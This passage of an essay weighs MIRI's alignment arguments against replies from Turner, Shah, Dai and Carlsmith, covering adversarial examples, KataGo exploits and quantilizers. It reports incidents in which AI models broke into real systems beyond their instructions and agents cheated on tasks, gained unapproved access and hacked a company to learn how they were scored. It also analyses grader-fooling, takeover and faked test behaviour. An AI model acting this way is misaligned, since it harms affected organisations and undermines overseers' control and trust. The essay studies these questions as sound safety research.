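Trained networks do contain hidden errors of the kind MIRI describes. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone finds by search and that a model judges wrongly, though it judges similar ordinary inputs correctly. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported them in image classifiers in 2013, and Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published a simple recipe a year later. For an image x with the correct label y, work out how the classifier's error J changes with each pixel, and then shift every pixel by a tiny amount ε in the direction that increases the error:

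x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

In their best-known example, a network was 57.7% confident that a picture showed a panda, but 99.3% confident that an altered version, which looks the same to a person, showed a gibbon.

Zack Davis's essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024) discusses the usual remedy, *adversarial training*, in which developers generate such pictures during training and teach the network their correct labels. This removes many of the errors on pictures close to ordinary images, and it can also bring the network's concepts closer to human ones. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues found in 2018 that changing a picture to raise its score for some class on a network trained this way tends to make the picture look more like that class to people too. If an AI's values responded to training in the same way, searching for high U would more often find high V. Even so, when Brian Bartoldson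 and colleagues reported a new record for accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, in 2024, their network still got about a quarter of the pictures wrong.

Go programs are a harder test because they play far better than any human. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, a leading Go program, and rewarded it for winning. Amateurs could beat the adversary, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength. It exploited KataGo's failure to recognize in time when a large ring-shaped group of stones is about to be captured.

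*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng and colleagues, 2024) describes three defenses. The researchers trained KataGo on hand-built examples of the problem, trained it against a series of adversaries, and replaced its network with one of a different design. New adversaries beat the three defended programs in 91%, 81% and 78% of games, mostly with variations on the same trick.

KataGo learned from the results of games, so no biased rater misled it. Its mistake was a false belief about which positions are safe, which is the kind of error that reality should correct, according to item 21. The mistake persisted because it rarely led to a loss in KataGo's games against itself. The case supports MIRI's claim that excellent average performance can hide serious flaws, but it also weakens the contrast between beliefs and goals. Wang and colleagues needed a specially trained program to find the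 flaw, but human experts could then exploit it without a computer's help.

*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026) listed adversarial robustness among the problems that were still not fully solved.

### What the models of 2026 show

Soares said in 2022 that if AIs answered moral questions as well as they answered other questions, he would not count it as much evidence either way. He also predicted that AIs would improve on measures of alignment before the turn, creating a false sense of security. He said a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could seeing AIs pass certain levels of capability without a turn, though he couldn't say which levels. Full superintelligence without a turn could also change his mind, but it would come too late to matter. He admitted that skeptics might therefore stay skeptical until it was too late, and said he did not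 find this convenient.

The improvement he predicted has happened. According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who works at Claude's developer, Anthropic, considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. He would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want after full reflection over what a typical person would.

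In April 2026, Anthropic reported a "striking leap" in test scores for Claude Mythos Preview and decided against a general release. A critic quoted in *Claude Mythos: The System Card* objected to Anthropic calling it the most aligned model so far. The critic argued that predicting what an examiner wants to see is itself a capability, so Anthropic could claim only that the model had set new high scores on its alignment tests.

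Claude models have also broken into outside companies' systems during security exercises. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four such incidents, which found that the models tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real and recklessly pursued their tasks even when this could do harm. The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5. When researchers reran parts of it with stronger hints that the setting was real, the model behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

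Some of this fits the second premise. The flaw was serious, Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed how serious, and its investigators could not find a single cause. But it does not look like a sharp left turn. The models kept to their assigned tasks, and Anthropic found no sign of other goals or of attempts to hide their actions. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The investigators also found that more alignment training reduced the biased reasoning. Soares had said in advance that better scores would not count against him, but Pope's view predicts this pattern more directly.

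A week after Anthropic's assessment came out, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, pointed to different incidents from that summer. Large groups of OpenAI's agents had worked together to cheat on tasks and gain resources and internet access, and some had hacked another company, Hugging Face. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in August that the main motive for the hack seemed to be finding out how an evaluation was scored. This is closer to Wentworth's prediction of an AI that cares more about the rating process than about what the ratings are for.

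Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, is hopeful because models improve step by step. "We can evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models," he says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. But Yudkowsky argues in "AGI Ruin" that some problems will first appear in an AI already strong enough to kill everyone, when nobody will get a second try. Leike's approach depends on finding each flaw while mistakes are still recoverable. Anthropic found this flaw in time to train newer models that showed less of it, but only after its models had broken into real systems.

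## Whether a capable AI would search out the extremes of its own values

A flaw in an AI's values does the damage MIRI predicts only if the AI searches for the options where the flaw matters most. MIRI's third premise is that a capable AI will do so, because being capable means finding options that score higher. Alex Turner agrees that some AIs would behave this way, but he argues in a series of essays from 2022 that whether an AI does so depends on its values, and that nobody has to build an AI that behaves this way.

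### Wanting diamonds and wanting a high score

Turner imagines a mother whose son has been goofing off at school. Suppose she could make him want either to work hard or to do whatever she would rate as hard work. Either boy would behave well at first. But as the boy who wants good ratings gets smarter, he has a reason to study his mother's judgment. He notices that she has a crush on the gym teacher and would rate a plan slightly higher if it kept him near the gym. Much later, he discovers that if he draws certain scribbles on a blackboard and tilts his head at 63 degrees, his mental model of his mother gives a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. He does it because all he wants is a high rating. The boy who wants to work hard ignores the scribbles because drawing them isn't hard work.

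A *grader* is any procedure that scores plans. Turner expects that an AI aiming only for a high score will look for plans that fool the grader, and that a powerful AI will find them. He is about 95% confident that people will not train a grader that can withstand an equally intelligent AI, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter than the AI. Yudkowsky's argument assumes that human values are complicated, but Turner blames the design in which an AI pursues a grader's score, because he thinks it would fail even for a simple goal such as planting flowers.

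He thinks an AI that wants diamonds would behave differently. Suppose it thinks of simulating a hostile superintelligence, which would persuade it that the simulation was producing huge numbers of diamonds. The AI would rate this plan very highly afterward, but it has to choose beforehand, when it can foresee that the plan would produce a false belief and few diamonds. It therefore drops the idea and works on better ways of making diamonds.

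If this is right, an AI's values don't have to give the correct answer for every conceivable input. Turner's example is a man who is kind to his wife everywhere except in one vacation home, where he becomes abusive. If he knows this while he is elsewhere, he will avoid the house and try to fix the problem.

Turner accepts that such agents can fool themselves. A correspondent suggested that the hard-working boy might read some popular neuroscience and ask a friend to operate on his brain to make him more diligent. Turner agreed that this could happen, but answered that the boy would be making an honest mistake, while the boy who wants ratings is looking for mistakes to exploit.

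Turner also sketches how a diamond-making AI might plan. It starts with a plan to do nothing, thinks of five changes, adopts the first one that it expects to produce more diamonds, and repeats this until it can't find an improvement. Thousands of these small selections can add up to a strong one, even though the process seems much milder than ranking every possible plan. The AI's protection comes from its ability to foresee which thoughts would mislead it, not from comparing only a few plans at a time.

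### Why would the selected plans be good?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made the strongest reply in the comments on Turner's essays. He wrote that if an AI is to do difficult things for people, the plans it carries out must be very strongly selected, whatever happens inside it. There must therefore be a reason the plans are selected for good outcomes and not for something slightly different. In nearly every proposal he knew of, the reason was that people supply information about what is good, and that process can go wrong.

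Shah asks why the mother wouldn't end up with a boy who values challenges that require hard work. That boy would keep enrolling in harder courses, and his grades would keep falling. Similarly, trainers might reward an AI for thinking "this will make pretty, transparent rocks" because the thought led to diamonds in training. Once powerful, the AI might cover the universe in clear quartz.

These examples show a limit of Turner's argument. An AI has a reason to avoid overestimating how well a plan serves its own values, U, because such mistakes lead to less of what it wants. But U can also differ from V, what people actually want, and the AI has no such reason to bring U closer to V. An AI that likes transparent rocks, for example, is right that making quartz serves its values. The man in Turner's example stays away from the house only because the rest of his values condemn what he does there.

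Turner answers that values are many small influences on an agent's decisions, each active in certain situations, rather than scores for it to maximize. Someone who stopped salivating at the word "candy" would still love candy. Shah agrees that a missing influence does little harm, but he worries about influences that point at the wrong thing, such as pictures of diamonds instead of real ones.

He also argues that ordinary work can give an AI a reason to loosen its concepts. Suppose an AI that wants diamonds finds a cheaper manufacturing process that leaves impurities in them. It has to decide how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond. It has so many factories that even a 0.001% gain in efficiency is enormous, so it has a strong incentive to decide that the impure stones count. Turner would say that the AI wants to get the answer right. But it can only check its answer against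 its own idea of a diamond, and its designers might have drawn the line elsewhere.

Shah concedes that this argument doesn't apply to an AI with good values. He would be happy with a powerful AI that directly held his own current values, imperfect as they are, and he expects most AIs in the near to medium term to have direct goals rather than to seek a grader's approval. Turner concedes in turn that an AI's values have to be fairly good, and that a superintelligence that cared only about something like paperclips would kill everyone.

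Turner has shown that imperfect values do not by themselves make an AI search for ways to deceive itself. MIRI's argument does not depend on the claim that they do, because an AI that pursues U skillfully and honestly will still push the world toward high U. Whether this is disastrous depends on the errors that training leaves in U. As Neth's example of happiness and beauty showed, giving a good slightly too little weight may do almost no harm, while leaving it out of U can eliminate it from the world.

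### Human values under the same pressure

Turner often uses people as evidence. He believes his brother cares about him imperfectly, yet he expects that if his brother became a superintelligent dictator, the future would still contain a lot that Turner values. He argues that if slight errors in values always led to disaster under strong optimization, his brother's rule would have to be a disaster too.

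Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, gives a reason to doubt this. Machine-learning systems often fail on unusual inputs, and he sees no reason to expect human values to be different. People may judge sensibly only within a small range of situations. An AI sincerely trying to help could push them out of that range, perhaps by giving them power faster than their morals could adapt or by inventing irresistible entertainment. In trying to find out what people most want, it might in effect search for inputs that break their judgment, such as an extremely persuasive but wrong moral argument.

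One researcher replied that people can reason explicitly and notice when a situation is confusing them. Dai agreed that this helps, but pointed out that intuition and reasoning can both be wrong in the same direction. He thought the safeguard might stop most human manipulators but would probably fail against a much stronger optimizer. He suggested that Nazism and cults are cases where it has already failed.

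Dai's point weakens Turner's evidence from humans, because nobody has seen whether kind people would stay kind if they could search as widely as a superintelligence. It also makes V harder to define, because what fully informed people want may depend on who informed them and in what order. An AI that copied a person's values perfectly would copy these weaknesses too. If perfect values are required, no human's values would qualify either, and the question becomes how much optimization imperfect values can withstand.

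Even an AI that never tries to fool itself may meet others that try to fool it. Dai thinks attackers have an advantage because an AI can easily check whether it has changed someone's mind, while a defender has trouble telling manipulation from useful information. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR AI, 2023) argues that an aligned AI with exploitable flaws would not necessarily be dangerous, especially if it could improve itself enough to fix them. But if even superintelligent AIs can't get rid of such flaws, they might often exploit one another.

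### An AI that refuses to seize power

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) as a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, shortly before he joined Anthropic. He accepts for the sake of argument that if an AI optimizes the long-term future hard enough for slightly wrong values, the result will be roughly worthless to people. But he doesn't think developers should be building that kind of AI.

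Yudkowsky calls an AI a "sovereign" if its values are so good that people could let it optimize the future without ever correcting it. Carlsmith points out that even a perfect sovereign would take over the world, though it would then use it well. He instead wants AIs that follow instructions and reject any option that involves seizing power or resisting shutdown.

Carlsmith thinks these refusals can tolerate more error because they work as filters on actions. An honest person checks whether a statement would be a lie and, if so, doesn't make it, even if that leads to telling five lies later. They aren't looking for the most honest action possible, so nothing pushes the concept of honesty to an extreme. He compares this to recognizing cats in unfamiliar photographs, which takes a less exact idea of a cat than creating the most catlike image possible.

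An AI could therefore have quite alien motives and still be safe. Carlsmith imagines one that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matched honesty throughout its training but differs from it in some cases. This AI is dangerous only if it meets one of those cases and the difference leads it to do something catastrophic, such as seizing power. Showing that its motives are strange doesn't show that either condition will be met. Carlsmith says he has seen arguments that slightly wrong values lead to a worthless future, but no comparable argument that slightly wrong rules of conduct lead to a takeover.

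Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that an AI with many drives will probably have at least one that no amount of resources can satisfy. Carlsmith answers that such a drive gives the AI some reason to take over, but its other motives and the risk of failure could outweigh it. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the AI would risk or give up almost nothing by taking over. That may be true of a superintelligence, but it is much less plausible for the somewhat weaker AIs that he hopes will help people solve the rest of the problem.

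The main difficulty, which he acknowledges, is that people will want some AIs to pursue long-term results. If an AI is supposed to make as much money as it can over ten years, its rules get in the way, and it has a reason to look for a plan they don't cover. Suppose, for illustration, that its honesty filter wrongly passes one dishonest plan in 10,000. An AI that thought of a single dishonest plan would almost certainly reject it, but if it went through 100,000 dishonest plans in search of profit, it would find about ten that passed. A filter that works well on the actions an AI happens to consider can fail once the AI searches for exceptions.

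A questioner raised this problem at Carlsmith's talk in December 2025, pointing out that an image classifier looks reliable partly because it doesn't search. Carlsmith agreed that intense search is a reason to worry about how an AI's good behavior will carry over to new situations. But he thought a rule that rejects certain actions might be less vulnerable than a goal the AI maximizes, and he wasn't sure it would be very hard to block enough of the bad plans.

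He raises other reservations in his essay. A rule with too little weight will give way when the stakes are high, and too much weight will make the AI too cautious to be useful. Alien motives make an AI's behavior harder to predict, and his argument does not rule out an AI that fakes good behavior during testing. He calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with strange drives to turn down power. He is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that this could work, but he shares their alarm at having to try.

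Yudkowsky and Soares had already answered one version of Carlsmith's argument in the online material for their book. This version says there is little reason to worry if today's AIs behave strangely mostly in extreme cases. They replied that a superintelligence would "constantly be in situations that are radically unlike its training environment" because it would be more intelligent and have more options. Carlsmith considers this plausible but thinks developers could avoid it. They could raise an AI's abilities only while it has no chance to do serious harm, test it at that level, and give it more freedom afterward. They could also keep training it on samples of its real work, so that the work never becomes unfamiliar.

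A commenter on the essay doubted that training would make such rules part of what the AI really wants. The AI might come to care mainly about finishing its tasks and learn only to avoid breaking the rules openly, in which case it would see an order to stop as an obstacle. The break-ins by Claude models fit this worry fairly well, since the models were pursuing assigned tasks rather than an alien vision of the future. Their restraint failed when a rule conflicted with a goal, which is where Carlsmith expects the most trouble.

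### Could an AI search less hard?

If the problem comes from searching hard for the best option, designers might build an AI that settles for a good one. Researchers call this *mild optimization*. Its simplest form is *satisficing*, which means accepting any option above some threshold.

Yudkowsky uses his cauldron example to show that an AI whose utility is capped can still go to extremes to maximize its probability of reaching the cap. Suppose the AI's utility is 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. Flooding the workshop no longer earns extra utility. But the AI can't be certain that the cauldron will stay full, since someone might remove water or a part might break. If it fills the cauldron and stops, it has a 99.9% chance of success. If it builds a crowd of helpers that keep refilling the cauldron, the chance rises to 99.99%. The helpers raise its expected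 utility from 0.999 to 0.9999, so it builds them.

Designers could instead make the AI a satisficer, which accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.999. Filling the cauldron and stopping would then be good enough, but so would flooding the workshop, and the choice between them would depend on which plan the AI thought of first. Yudkowsky points out that some other part of the system might favor an extreme plan for an unrelated reason. For example, the component that suggests plans might be minimizing disk use. A satisficer might even build a maximizer to do the job, since that plan would also meet the threshold.

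Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a more careful design called a *quantilizer*, which MIRI announced in 2015. It starts from a distribution γ over actions, which might reflect how likely a person would be to take each one. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks one of the remaining actions at random, with probability proportional to γ.

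This makes each action in the top fraction 1/q times as likely as before and rules out the rest. As long as harm can't be negative, it follows that

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of γ

With q = 0.01, the AI picks from the top 1% of actions, and its expected harm is at most 100 times the baseline. If a person acting normally would cause a disaster one time in a million, the quantilizer would cause one no more than once in 10,000 times. The bound covers harms that nobody thought to include in U, and a maximizer has no such bound. *When to use quantilization* adds that if designers limit how much more likely any action can become than under the baseline, quantilizing gives the highest expected U within that limit.

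Quantilizing makes an AI less useful. If the scores under γ follow a bell curve, the top 1% average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of a million draws averages about 4.9. Matching that would require a q of about one in a million, and the bound would then allow a million times the baseline harm. A quantilizer is also unlikely to cure a disease if almost nothing a person would ordinarily do leads to a cure. MIRI warns that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games too. If a disaster takes ten particular choices in a row, and the AI quantilizes each one separately with q = 0.01, that sequence can become up to 100¹⁰ times as likely as under γ.

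Yudkowsky doubts that designers can make "don't try so hard" apply to every part of an AI and to every helper it builds. By the same reasoning, an AI can exploit a flawed definition of mildness. If it must keep its effect on the world below some limit, but searches hard for the best plan within that limit, it will tend to find plans whose effects the definition doesn't count. He still lists limited optimization among the few approaches that might work.

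A quantilizer is less exposed to this objection because it picks at random instead of searching for the plan that best exploits a rule. If the baseline γ makes some harmful action too likely, quantilizing multiplies the error by at most 1/q. Best-of-n selection, the method in OpenAI's reward-model experiments, has a similar guarantee, because choosing among n answers makes any given answer at most n times as likely. But the baseline there is the language model itself. If training has taught the model to propose harmful plans, a limit on how much selection can multiply the harm offers little protection.
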